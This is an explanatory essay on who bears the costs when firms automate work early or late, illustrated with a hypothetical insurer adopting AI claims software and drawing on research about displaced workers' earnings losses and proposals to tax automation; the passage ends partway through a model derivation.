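# Who bears the costs of automating too early versus too late

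## Automating too early, automating too late, and who can end up paying

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. When a firm starts automating and how fast it proceeds both affect who bears the cost. The cost may fall on workers who lose their jobs, but also on the firm's owners, its customers, or people with no connection to the firm.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 people in its claims department. They record accidents and damage, check whether the policy covers the loss, decide how much to pay and settle with the customer. About 389,700 people in the United States do this kind of work, at a median wage of $78,020 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. A software company offers the insurer an AI system and promises that it can do the work of 400 of the 1,000, a figure invented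 here to keep the sums simple.

Travelers, a large American insurer, has an AI voice assistant that takes first reports of car damage by phone. OpenAI (2026), which supplies the model, reports that 85 to 90 percent of customers who use the assistant finish filing their claim through it. Filing is only the first step, though, and Travelers still gives complex cases to people. Claims adjusters, who investigate and settle claims, have a lower opinion of such tools. TechSpot reported that many described mistakes that workers then have to fix, and when the job site Glassdoor analyzed adjusters' reviews of their employers, 98 percent of those that mentioned AI were negative. That figure probably overstates the discontent, since people with a grievance are more likely to mention AI in a review. Even so, an insurer that looks only at the vendor's numbers would miss these complaints.

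### Two meanings of "too early"

Suppose the insurer abolishes the 400 posts and the system then misreads policies and loses documents. The insurer automated too early because the technology was not ready. Policyholders wait longer for their money, the remaining 600 employees spend their days correcting errors, and the insurer may have to rehire some people. The displaced workers, who lost their jobs because the insurer abolished their posts and not because they performed poorly, suffer a loss that benefits nobody.

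Firms seem willing to cut jobs before they know whether automation will bring returns. *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) cites research by the consultancy Gartner on organizations that had tried out or deployed "autonomous business" technology. About 80 percent of them had reduced their workforce, and those with strong returns had cut jobs at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative ones. This suggests that the decision to cut depends rather little on whether the technology has brought returns, though it doesn't show that any particular cut was premature.

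Even if the system works perfectly from its first day, the cut can come too early because the workers are not ready. The 400 know insurance and little else, they have mortgages, and the other insurers in the area are buying the same software. *Inefficient Automation*, by Beraja and Zorzi, models an economy with similar difficulties, in which displaced workers take a long time to move into other work and can borrow only a little in the meantime. Firms in the model don't take into account that automation lowers these workers' incomes early in the transition, just when they run out of credit. They therefore automate too much too soon, even though the machines work.

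A better model next year may no longer misread policies, but it will not create retraining places or vacancies, and it may leave more people looking for them by making more jobs redundant. An insurer can test the system on a few thousand claims before it dismisses anyone, but a successful test won't show where 400 people will find work.

### When automation starts and how fast it goes

The start date of automation is distinct from its pace, meaning how many years it takes to spread to a given extent. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) isolates pace by comparing two hypothetical transitions that eventually automate the same amount of work. The slow one takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption, and the fast one takes 4.4 years.

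Combining start and pace gives four paths. For the claims department they might look like this, if the insurer on a gradual path simply stops replacing people who leave:

| Path | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Early and gradual | Stops hiring in 2027 and reaches 600 staff in about 2036 |
| Early and abrupt | Dismisses 400 people in 2027 |
| Late and gradual | Waits until 2033, then stops hiring and reaches 600 staff in about 2042 |
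| Late and abrupt | Waits until 2033, then dismisses 400 people at once |

The nine years on the gradual paths come from official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 21,600 openings a year in claims work, roughly 5.5 percent of the jobs, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. Shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave is called attrition, and it can happen much faster. Chief claims officers told the consultancy Deloitte that their attrition rate averaged 20 percent, which presumably also counts people who leave for a rival insurer. At that rate the department would shrink to 600 people in a little over two years without dismissing anyone.

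ERGO, a German insurer owned by Munich Re, has taken an approach close to early, gradual automation. Eurofound's *Ergo, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026) reports that the company plans to cut about 1,000 of its roughly 15,000 German jobs by 2030, some 200 a year, through attrition, early retirement and severance pay, and has set up 500 reskilling positions. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the cuts affect simple, repetitive telephone and claims work and that the company has ruled out forced redundancies in that period. The annual cuts equal about 1.3 percent of the German staff, which ordinary departures could largely cover.

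The American insurance broker Acrisure is moving faster. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut 2,250 jobs, about 11 percent of its worldwide workforce, through 2027, Snape reports. Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of Allianz, is somewhere between the two. After six months of talks with its works councils, it plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 jobs through severance and early retirement, Kahl (2026) reports in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*.

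A firm can start automating late and go slowly, or start early and go fairly fast, as Acrisure did. But people who argue for acting soon assume that a late start means a fast change. They reason roughly that if an insurer puts off the new system while its rivals adopt it, the rivals' costs fall, they lower their premiums, and the insurer's customers begin to leave. The insurer then has perhaps two years to catch up. With attrition at 5.5 percent, about 110 people leave voluntarily in that time and the other 290 lose their jobs. If the insurer had started nine years earlier, it would not have needed to dismiss any of them.

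The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the two years. If rivals are also slow, the insurer can take its time whenever it starts. If attrition is 20 percent, 360 people leave within two years and starting late does little harm. So how strong the case for acting soon is depends on competition and staff turnover, which both differ a great deal between industries.

How fast a single firm automates also matters less to its workers than it may seem. If one insurer dismisses 400 people in a year when everyone else is hiring, most of them may find work quickly. If every insurer sheds 5 percent of its staff each year, a displaced adjuster competes with many others for each job. Levy Yeyati's two transitions describe a whole economy, and he allows for individual firms to move in jumps.

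### Who can end up paying

Economists use the word incidence for who bears a cost in the end, whoever pays it first. The term comes from the study of taxes, where the person who bears a tax can be completely different from the one who legally owes it (*Economic Report of the President*, 2004). When the United States taxes imports, for example, the American importer sends the money to the government, but the foreign seller might cut its price to keep the customer, and then the foreigner bears the tax. In 2025, though, nearly 90 percent of the tariff burden fell on American firms and consumers, according to New York Fed economists in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The think tank ITIF (2026) reports that in the first eight months of that year, a 10 percent tariff raised import prices by 9.4 percent and lowered the exporters' prices by 0.6 percent.

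Costs can also shift from employers to employees. The US Congressional Budget Office, like most economists, assumes that employers pass their share of payroll taxes on to employees through lower wages. If a law made insurers pay for retraining, the remaining staff might likewise bear part of the cost.

The 400 posts in the claims department, at $78,020 each, cost the insurer $31.2 million a year in wages. If all 400 people find new jobs at $68,020, they lose $4 million a year in total, and society as a whole is $27.2 million a year better off, less the cost of the AI system. If none of them ever works again, they lose every dollar the insurer saves, and the automation has only moved money from the staff to the insurer. These figures leave out the value of free time and any benefits the staff receive. Most real cases lie between these two outcomes.

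At least seven groups can end up with part of the cost:

- Displaced workers, through months without pay, lower wages afterwards, or labor-force exit, which means giving up both work and the search for it.
- People the firm never hires. Attrition spares those who already have jobs and closes the door to newcomers. According to Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, postings for junior adjusters have fallen by close to 50 percent since early 2024, against 15 percent for entry-level jobs in general, though cost pressure and a wider hiring slowdown may explain some of that.
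- The staff who stay. One adjuster whom Insurance Business quotes often spends 15 to 20 minutes correcting mistakes the AI has made.
- Owners, who pay for a system that disappoints, or who miss years of savings if they wait too long. They can also gain. The claim call center staff at Travelers is "down by a third", and its chief executive expects the savings to improve the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes out again on claims, according to Agency Checklists' *Travelers Deepens AI Strategy as Innovation 2.0 Takes Shape* (2026).
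- Customers, through wrongly handled claims if the insurer goes too early and through higher premiums if it goes too late. So far there is little sign of worse service in American claims work: in JD Power's 2026 survey, satisfaction with property claims rose and payments came faster.
- Taxpayers, who finance unemployment and disability benefits and lose the tax on wages that nobody earns any more. Levy Yeyati treats disability insurance as the typical way out for workers in mid-career and retirement as the way out for older ones.
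- Towns. Travelers plans to merge four claim call centers into two, which leaves two places without one. ERGO's agreement with the trade union ver.di, by contrast, broadly protects seven office locations through 2030, according to Coverager's *ERGO and union agree to job protection framework through 2030*.

Some costs also fall on other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that a company that automates keeps all the savings, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales because displaced workers spend less everywhere. A cost that a decision puts on others, and that the decision maker doesn't count, is called an externality.

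### Adding up losses over many years

A lost job can cost a worker money for decades, while a severance payment comes all at once. To compare them, economists convert future sums into their present value, which is what they are worth today, with later sums counting for less. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $100 due in a year is worth $96.15 today, because $96.15 in the bank would grow to $100 by then. The present value of a sum due in *t* years is that sum divided by 1.04 to the power *t*.

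If the adjuster whose pay fell from $78,020 to $68,020 earns $10,000 less each year for 20 years, the losses add up to $200,000. Their present value is about $135,900 at a 4 percent interest rate and about $163,500 at 2 percent.

If the job loss happens five years later, its present value at 4 percent drops to about $111,700. That adjuster is no better off than one who loses the job today, because the loss is just as large when it comes. Waiting also shrinks the present value of the insurer's savings in the same proportion. So if only the date changes, any automation worth doing is worth doing now. Waiting makes sense only if something will improve in the meantime, such as the software, the number of retraining places, or the share of staff who are due to retire anyway.

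In Levy Yeyati's model, one more displaced worker at the busiest moment of the slower transition costs society 2.51 years of average earnings in present value. Of this, 1.22 years come from that worker's own transition, and the other 1.29 fall on people who share the same limited retraining capacity. These results depend on how much capacity the model assumes. Doubling it reduces the part that falls on others to 0.31 years.

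### Three positions

People who agree that automation has costs recommend different policies. Some would slow automation down while displaced workers adjust, usually with a temporary tax on the technology. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) calculate how large such taxes should be and conclude that Colombia should have opened its economy to trade more gradually than it did in 1990. Others would automate sooner, because each year of delay forfeits that year's gains and because they expect an early start to allow a gentler transition. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that US government policy already aims to speed AI up, partly to beat China. A third group would leave the pace to firms and compensate displaced workers, for example through wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when they take lower-paid jobs. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes a related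 view that AI is "normal automation" and that policy should mainly help workers leave exposed sectors.

A forecast about AI does not settle which of these is right. Tawil sorts forecasters into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within about a decade, the patient expect that to take several decades, and the excited expect more new work than lost work. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how many jobs it will create. Someone in the alarmed group could favor a tax, or could prefer to pay the workers and let automation proceed.

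The three positions differ on narrower questions of fact. All three depend on how much displaced workers lose, for how long, and whether cuts that firms make because of AI cause losses like those from past mass layoffs (large cuts in a firm's workforce within a short time). If AI cannot yet do the work, the case for automating sooner weakens, whatever happens to the workers. If firms that start late do not cut jobs more abruptly, that case also loses the argument that automating sooner is easier on workers. The disagreement between slowing down and compensating is partly about how much of the harm money can repair, and partly about who else gets hurt, since paying a displaced adjuster does not help the person behind her in the queue for retraining. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation brings sizable gains even where the government already runs generous social insurance, so those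 who would leave the pace alone have to explain why that result does not apply to AI.

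## What a mass layoff costs the workers who lose their jobs

American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and many of them, perhaps most, lost little money. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) makes this point and also describes a smaller group that loses a great deal, people with several years in the same job whose employer permanently cuts a large part of its workforce. Economists have followed such people for up to 20 years after the layoff, and all three positions on the pace of automation start from their findings.

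### Measuring the loss

The pay a worker loses in a layoff is the difference between what she earns afterward and what she would have earned if she had kept her job. Suppose she earned $60,000 before the layoff and earns $57,000 five years later, while similar workers who kept their jobs went from $60,000 to $66,000. She would probably have earned $66,000 too, so her loss is $9,000 a year, or 15 percent of her old pay. Comparing only her own pay before and after the layoff would put the loss at $3,000.

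Most studies repeat this comparison for every year from a few years before the layoff to many years after it. Economists call the method an event study. It usually relies on social security or unemployment insurance records, which show what each person earned from each employer but not why anyone left. Researchers therefore look at the employer. If its workforce shrank by 30 percent or more around the time a worker left, they count that worker as displaced, and accept that a few of the people they count may have quit. They then fit an equation like this one to the records:

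eᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDₖᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

On the left is eᵢₜ, the earnings of worker *i* in year *t*. The terms on the right divide those earnings into parts:

- αᵢ is the person effect, one fixed number for each worker. It absorbs whatever about the worker doesn't change, such as schooling or talent, so that someone who always earned less than others doesn't appear to have lost anything.
- γₜ is the year effect, one number for each calendar year that all workers share. It absorbs general wage growth and recessions.
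- βXᵢₜ allows for the fact that pay changes with age.
- Dₖᵢₜ equals 1 if year *t* is the *k*th year counted from the worker's layoff, and 0 otherwise. For someone who kept the job it is always 0.
- δₖ is the result that the researchers want. In the example above, δ for the fifth year would be −$9,000.
- uᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

A layoff should not affect anyone's pay five years before it happens, so a δ far from zero for that year would suggest that the two groups were never comparable. Pay often starts to fall closer to the layoff, because a firm in trouble cuts hours or sends people home for a few weeks. A study that used the last year before the layoff as its baseline would miss that part of the loss.

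These estimates assume that the displaced workers' pay would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison group's. But an employer may lay off people whose work was getting worse, and the person effect does not correct for that. This is one reason to focus on mass layoffs, since a firm that drops a third of its staff has less room to pick out weak performers. Davis and von Wachter also avoid the problem in one test by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, and they find very similar losses.

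### Pennsylvania, Connecticut and Washington State

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) set the pattern for most later work. It used quarterly earnings from 1974 through 1986 for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers. Each worker studied had been with the same firm since at least 1974, and 9,568 of them, mostly in their thirties or forties, left their firms between 1980 and 1986.

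Six years after leaving in a mass layoff, people were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their former pay. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. They had begun to fall behind three years before the layoff and were about $1,000 a quarter below the expected level just before it. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

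Losses were nearly the same in manufacturing as elsewhere, but they varied widely between industries. After five years, workers from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year and workers from finance and services $2,530. The layoffs also reduced the earnings of colleagues who stayed, relative to workers at other firms. As a result, when Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with people who had kept their jobs at the same firm, the estimated loss after five years was $1,200 a quarter instead of $1,500.

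The Pennsylvania figures leave out anyone who went a calendar year without wages. About 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never again had earnings in the state. Some had retired, moved away or started a business, but others had presumably given up on work, and their losses would be larger than any in the sample.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) used similar records from Connecticut and found smaller losses than in Pennsylvania, more than 30 percent at first and up to 15 percent after six years. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who drew unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had an unusually high share of them.

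Washington State requires employers to report hours as well as pay, because it uses hours to decide who can claim unemployment insurance. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) uses these records to separate how much of workers' lost earnings came from fewer hours and how much from lower hourly pay. It compares 2,690 people who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, during and just after the Great Recession, with 13,290 people who stayed with the same employer through 2014.

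Lachowska and colleagues found that five years after the layoff, displaced workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group. In the first year, almost all of the loss came from lost hours. By the fifth year, lost hours explained only about 30 percent of it and lower hourly pay about 70 percent. Someone who used to earn $60,000 would then be losing $9,600 a year, roughly $2,900 from shorter hours and $6,700 from lower hourly pay.

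Everyone in the Washington sample had claimed unemployment insurance at some time, so the best comparison for their 16 percent loss is with claimants elsewhere. In a June 2018 draft, Lachowska and colleagues put claimants' losses after five years at about 24 percent in Pennsylvania and 32 percent in Connecticut. They attribute part of the difference to local industry. Many of the Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs as the steel industry declined, and shipbuilding workers were overrepresented in the Connecticut sample, while no single industry collapsed in Washington.

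### Losing a job when unemployment is high

Davis and von Wachter used nationwide Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 to add up workers' losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff. They discounted future losses at 5 percent a year and expressed the total in years of the worker's former pay. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when the national unemployment rate was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years of earnings, while those who lost them when the rate was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years.

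For someone who earned $60,000, that is a present value of $84,000 or $168,000, equivalent to losing a steady $6,400 or $12,800 or so a year for 20 years. Actual losses start much higher and then shrink. In the first year, workers lost 39 percent of their former pay if they were laid off in a recession and 25 percent if they were laid off in an expansion. Ten to 20 years later, they were still losing 15 to 20 percent after a layoff in a recession and about 10 percent after one in an expansion.

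The cost does not jump at one particular unemployment rate, though the steps are uneven:

| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Years of earnings lost | Loss for someone on $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 1.06 | $63,600 |
| 5.0 to 5.9 percent | 1.56 | $93,600 |
| 6.0 to 6.9 percent | 1.58 | $94,800 |
| 7.0 to 7.9 percent | 2.07 | $124,200 |
| 8 percent or more | 2.82 | $169,200 |

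These averages describe men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years in the job at firms with 50 or more employees. They exclude government workers and some service industries. Men who met these conditions made up about a third of male employees of that age in the industries covered. Women with the same tenure lost slightly less, an average of 1.5 years of earnings compared with 1.7 for men. The records did not yet cover 20 years for the later layoffs, so Davis and von Wachter assumed a common rate of recovery after the tenth year. Because the method requires a record of earnings before the layoff, it can't measure what people lose when a firm stops hiring and they never get the job.

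Applied loosely to the insurer that abolishes 400 claims posts at $78,020 each, the two averages imply that its former staff would lose about $44 million if the layoff came in a good year for jobs and about $87 million in a bad one. Twenty years of saved wages have a present value of about $408 million at the same 5 percent discount rate. Nothing obliges the insurer to make up the staff's losses, but it could do so even in the bad year and still come out ahead if the AI system does the work, the posts would otherwise have lasted twenty years, and the system costs less than the remaining $321 million or so.

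Studies of Germany and Connecticut also show that layoffs cost workers more in bad times. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, found that earnings losses in Germany nearly double in downturns. In Connecticut, Couch and two researchers at the state's labor department found that people who lost their jobs in a recession had lasting losses, while those who lost them in better times had negligible long-term losses, UConn Today reports. The Connecticut findings are more optimistic than the national figures, in which even layoffs during expansions leave a gap of about 10 percent.

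The state of the job market at the time of a layoff is one of the few things that can change the size of a worker's loss and not just its date. Workers who are laid off while jobs are plentiful lose roughly half as much as those laid off in a deep slump, so an employer that puts off cuts until a recession forces them makes each worker's loss larger. The unemployment rate is only a rough guide, however, because it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in losses across the years that Davis and von Wachter studied.

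### Why earnings stay low

By the fifth year, most displaced workers still in the labor force have jobs again, so time without work can't explain much of their continuing losses. Their old jobs must have paid more than their new ones do.

Part of the loss in pay may come from skills that are useful mainly to the old employer. A claims adjuster who has spent ten years with one insurer knows its policies, its software and the repair shops it uses, and much of this is worth little to another employer. Workers who find a new job in the same industry also lose a lot, which they would not if their skills were equally useful across it. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced manufacturing workers who took a job in exactly the same narrow industry ended up earning 20 percent less than expected, about the same as the 18 percent lost by those who moved to another branch of manufacturing. Those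 who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less than expected.

Another possibility is that the old employer paid well. Some firms pay nearly everyone more than the same people would earn elsewhere. Economists estimate this premium from how much people's pay tends to rise when they join a firm and fall when they leave it.

In Germany, the loss of this employer premium explains most of the lasting fall in wages. Schmieder and colleagues paired each displaced man with a very similar man at a similar employer who did not lose his job that year. The displaced men earned almost €10,000 (nearly 30 percent) less in the first year and about €4,500 (15 percent) less after ten years. Their daily wages fell by 8 to 9 percent at first. The premium their employers paid fell by about 6 percent and hardly recovered over 15 years. Men displaced in a recession ended up at even lower-paying firms, which explains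 much of why their losses were greater. Men who went straight into another job lost about 5 percent of their wage, and most of that loss disappeared over time, while men who spent a long time out of work had large and lasting losses.

In the Washington records, by contrast, 70 percent of displaced workers moved to employers that paid a premium at least as high as their old employer's, yet their wages still fell. Lost premiums explain only 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay after five years. Lachowska and colleagues attribute 57 percent to the loss of a good match, meaning a pay advantage that a particular worker had with a particular employer because her abilities suited the job or the firm's internal pay rules favored her. The remaining 26 percent is a direct effect of the layoff, which may include lost seniority pay and new employers' suspicion of someone another firm let go.

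Schmieder and colleagues think differences between the two samples partly explain the disagreement. More of the displaced workers in Washington came from low-paying employers and had no premium to lose. With Washington's mix of employers, premiums would explain about 50 percent of the German wage loss instead of about 75 percent. With the German mix, they would explain a little over 30 percent of the Washington loss instead of about 15 percent. The severity of the Great Recession may account for some of the considerable gap that remains.

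Who bears the cost of a layoff depends partly on why the worker's earnings fall. When her skills lose their value, the economy produces less than it could, and nobody gains what she loses. If she instead loses a wage premium that was her share of the firm's profits, the owners may now keep part of that money. Retraining might help with lost skills, but it can't do much about a lost premium.

Davis and von Wachter note that displaced workers also change employers, industries and occupations more often and are out of work more often, and that their jobs remain less secure for up to ten years. They found that standard models of unemployment predict less than a quarter of the recorded losses. In the simplest of these models, a worker who loses a job soon finds one about as good, so policy advice based on the standard models is likely to understate what a layoff costs.

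### Higher death rates

Some of the harm is to workers' health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men who had held stable jobs in the 1970s to Social Security death records up to 2006. In the year after a mass layoff, death rates among long-serving men who lost their jobs were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 2 in 1,000 would normally have died that year, 3 or 4 did. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase lasts for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. The effect was small for men close to retirement.

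Sick workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would produce the same pattern even if layoffs did not harm health. To test for this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and found similar results. The men who lost the most pay also had the greatest increase in deaths. Lower average earnings could explain 50 to 75 percent of the long-run effect, and less stable earnings another 20 to 25 percent.

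However, Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and the two economists say their results may somewhat overstate the effect of a typical layoff. The estimates probably fit a layoff in a deep slump much better than one in a good year.

### The choice of comparison group

The Pennsylvania and Washington studies compare laid-off workers with people who kept their jobs for the whole period. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, objects that someone who escapes a layoff this year may still lose the job three years later, and that a fair comparison has to include that risk.

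Comparing laid-off workers with people who never lost a job can overstate a layoff's lasting effect on earnings. Suppose everyone earns $60,000 and has a 5 percent chance each year of losing the job. Someone who loses it goes a year without pay and then returns to the full wage, so a layoff does no lasting damage. Workers average $57,000 a year, whether or not they lost a job some time ago. But people who never lost a job during the study earn the full $60,000. A researcher who uses them for comparison will find a $3,000 gap every year the study runs and attribute it to the first layoff, though it comes from later ones.

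Krolikowski measured this error with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American households since 1968. The standard comparison gave a loss of about 25 percent ten years after the layoff. When the comparison group included everyone who had not lost a job in that particular year, even those who lost one later, the loss was under 5 percent. For someone earning $60,000, the estimated loss falls from about $15,000 a year to less than $3,000.

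The second figure is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of any later job losses that the first layoff caused. In the survey, people who had lost one job had a more than 10 percent chance a year of losing another in the first couple of years, compared with an average of 4.5 percent. Krolikowski calculates that if the first layoff caused all of the extra risk, the loss after ten years would be about 9 percent. The true figure for this survey then lies somewhere between 5 and 9 percent.

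The objection applies most strongly to the estimates of 25 percent in Pennsylvania and 16 percent in Washington. Both depend on the kind of comparison group that Krolikowski criticizes, so they probably overstate the effect of a single layoff. Davis and von Wachter require their comparison workers to stay in their jobs for only three years. Krolikowski describes their approach as similar in spirit to his own and finds that the two give similar results when he applies both to the survey. Schmieder and colleagues set no such condition and still find a loss of 15 percent after ten years.

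So this criticism mostly doesn't apply to the estimates of 1.4 and 2.8 years of lost earnings. The survey probably shows smaller losses because it counts household heads who lost any job, even one they had held only briefly, while the Social Security figures cover established workers in mass layoffs. The Social Security figures do depend on the comparison group, which leaves out anyone who quit or lost a job outside a mass layoff in those three years. Including these people would lower the estimated losses by about a quarter, from $84,000 and $168,000 to roughly $63,000 and $126,000. Davis and von Wachter, who chose the comparison group, argue that the higher estimates are closer to the truth.

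### How evenly the losses fall

An average loss of 1.4 years of pay could mean that everyone loses about that much, or that most people lose little and a few lose nearly everything. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examines how losses varied among workers displaced by every plant closure in West Germany from 2000 to 2005. It compares each displaced worker with a combination of up to 20 similar people whose combined earnings had followed the same path as the worker's before the closure.

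The most common loss over the first five years was about three months' pay, or $15,000 for someone earning $60,000 a year. Nearly a quarter of the displaced workers earned more than the workers they were compared with. A small group with very large losses raised the average. The workers who did well tended to change firm, occupation or region right away. Those who did badly moved less at first, then went from job to job for years without regaining their former pay.

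American records do not clearly show the same concentration of losses. Davis and von Wachter cite studies in which the median displaced worker loses about as much as the average one, which could not happen if a few people bore most of the cost. The difference may come from the method used in the German research, the country or the period, and nobody has settled which.

If the German result holds more widely, it is harder to direct help to the workers who will need it. Hanushek and colleagues could explain less than 20 percent of the differences in losses using what they knew about workers beforehand, including age and education. Two workers of the same age, sex and schooling who leave the same closing plant can have very different losses, and on the day of the layoff a government agency has little information to predict which of them will need the money.

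## The case for slowing automation while displaced workers adjust

If a government can't tell at the time of a layoff which workers will need money, it may do better to prevent some of the losses than to repair them. It could slow automation, for example with a temporary tax, which doesn't require knowing who the losers will be. The best argument for such a tax is that, without intervention, private firms automate faster than is good for society, even if reducing inequality is not a goal.

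### Why firms may automate too fast

A firm that ignores what happens to displaced workers does not necessarily automate too much. When software pushes down insurance adjusters' wages, each dollar they lose goes to an owner, a policyholder or a worker in another job. The insurer ignores these gains as well as the losses, and the two roughly cancel out. Economists therefore tend to regard harm that reaches people only through wages and prices as a question of fairness rather than waste.

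Beraja and Zorzi show that the losses and gains from automation stop canceling out when displaced workers are slow to move into other work and also lack credit in the meantime. These workers then have to cut their spending immediately, although part of their income will come back later.

Suppose the insurer is considering one last piece of automation. It would cost $10,000 this year, because the software costs money and the displaced adjusters are not yet producing anything elsewhere. In two years, when they are, it would bring in $10,816. At an interest rate of 4 percent the two sums are worth the same today, so the insurer is indifferent and would stop automating at this point. Suppose also that an adjuster's income falls by $10,000 now and rises by $10,816 in two years. If she can borrow at 4 percent, she is indifferent too. But if no bank will lend to her, and she is so short of money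 that she would pay 15 percent, the later sum is worth only about $8,180 to her today. The last piece of automation then leaves her about $1,820 worse off and the insurer no better off, so society would gain by doing without it.

This argument for a tax holds only if workers can neither change occupation at once nor borrow freely. If they could change occupation at once, their income would drop to a lower level and stay there, leaving them poorer but with no reason to borrow. If they could borrow freely, they would spread the loss over their whole lives. The earnings records fit the argument fairly well, since displaced workers' losses are largest in the first year and shrink later.

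Beraja and Zorzi model an imaginary government, or planner, that weighs everyone's welfare but doesn't try to make incomes more equal. It gives each worker a weight that falls as that worker's need for an extra dollar rises, so moving a dollar of lasting income from a well-paid to a badly paid worker counts as no improvement. If everyone could borrow, the planner would leave automation alone. Displaced workers can't, so it taxes automation, but only because of when their losses come. The more common argument for taxing robots, which Costinot and Werning among others have developed, accepts some loss of efficiency for more equality.

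In the simplest version of the model, no one has to end up worse off. The planner taxes automation and discourages some displaced workers from moving into the other occupation. Limiting these moves supports wages there and makes up for the tax.

In theory, paying displaced workers would work even better than taxing automation. If the government could pay them enough, at the right time, they would not need to borrow and there would be no reason for the tax. Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government can't do this fully, because it would have to know whom to pay, and the taxes that fund the payments could leave other people short of money.

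### How large the gain is

To quantify the argument, Beraja and Zorzi fit a larger version of the model to the United States since 1980. In the model, a little over half of workers start in routine occupations that machines can take over. Those who change occupation spend about four months out of work on average, and the first change permanently lowers their productivity by 18 percent. Unemployment benefits replace 40 percent of their former pay and the income tax is progressive, so any gain from slowing automation comes on top of this social insurance.

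Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its eventual level. The planner would stretch this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax would start at roughly 5 percent, rise to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade and fall to about zero by year 25.

Economists measure the benefit of slowing automation as the percentage rise in lifetime consumption that would make people equally well off. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, other workers lose 0.19 percent, and people who start work later lose 0.08 percent. For someone who spends $50,000 a year, these amount to a gain of $400, a loss of $95 and a loss of $40 a year, respectively. Society as a whole gains 0.20 percent. Some groups lose because this version leaves out the second policy, which supports wages in the other occupation, on the grounds that such programs have a mixed record.

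Much larger figures from earlier versions are still in circulation. In June 2022 Olson (2022) reported that the research called for cutting the speed of automation in half. The Beraja and Zorzi working paper of October 2022 and the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025 compare as follows:

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Years to get halfway, no tax | 20 | 16 |
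| Years to get halfway, best tax | 46.5 | 22 |
| Gain for society, planner indifferent to equality | 3.8 percent | 0.20 percent |

The gain in the published version is about a twentieth of the gain in the working paper. It is hard to attribute the difference to any one change because several assumptions changed. For example, workers discount the future at 10.2 percent a year in the working paper and at 4 percent in the published version. The published figures still favor slowing automation, but the improvement is modest.

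The claim that slowing automation brings sizable gains even alongside generous social insurance also comes from the working paper, in which paying $10,000 to every worker in an automated occupation raised welfare by only 0.3 percent. The published version instead estimates that helping these workers as much as the tax does would take $19,116 each, or about $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The $1.1 trillion would be a very large expense for the Treasury, but it doesn't measure the cost to society, because most of it would be transferred between people rather than used up.

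AI could make the gain from slowing automation larger or smaller than 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi find that the gain is larger when wages in the affected occupations fall behind faster than they did after 1980. But they note that AI tends to affect skilled, higher-income people, who can borrow more easily, so their argument probably applies better to cashiers than to claims adjusters.

### Workers who stay on a shrinking island

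Lehr and Restrepo justify a similar tax for a different reason. In their model, a tax is worthwhile even though firms don't automate wastefully, because a minority suffers a large temporary loss that the majority can reduce at a moderate cost to itself.

The model treats jobs as islands. Each island does one kind of work, and at first wages are the same everywhere. Then a technology arrives that can do the work of some islands, and it becomes cheaper over time. An employer there won't pay a worker more than the machine costs, so the wage on a disrupted island is

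w = (1 + τ) / A

where A is how much work a dollar's worth of the technology does and τ is the tax rate on it. If software can do an adjuster's work for $50,000 a year, adjusters earn $50,000. A 10 percent tax on the software raises their pay to $55,000.

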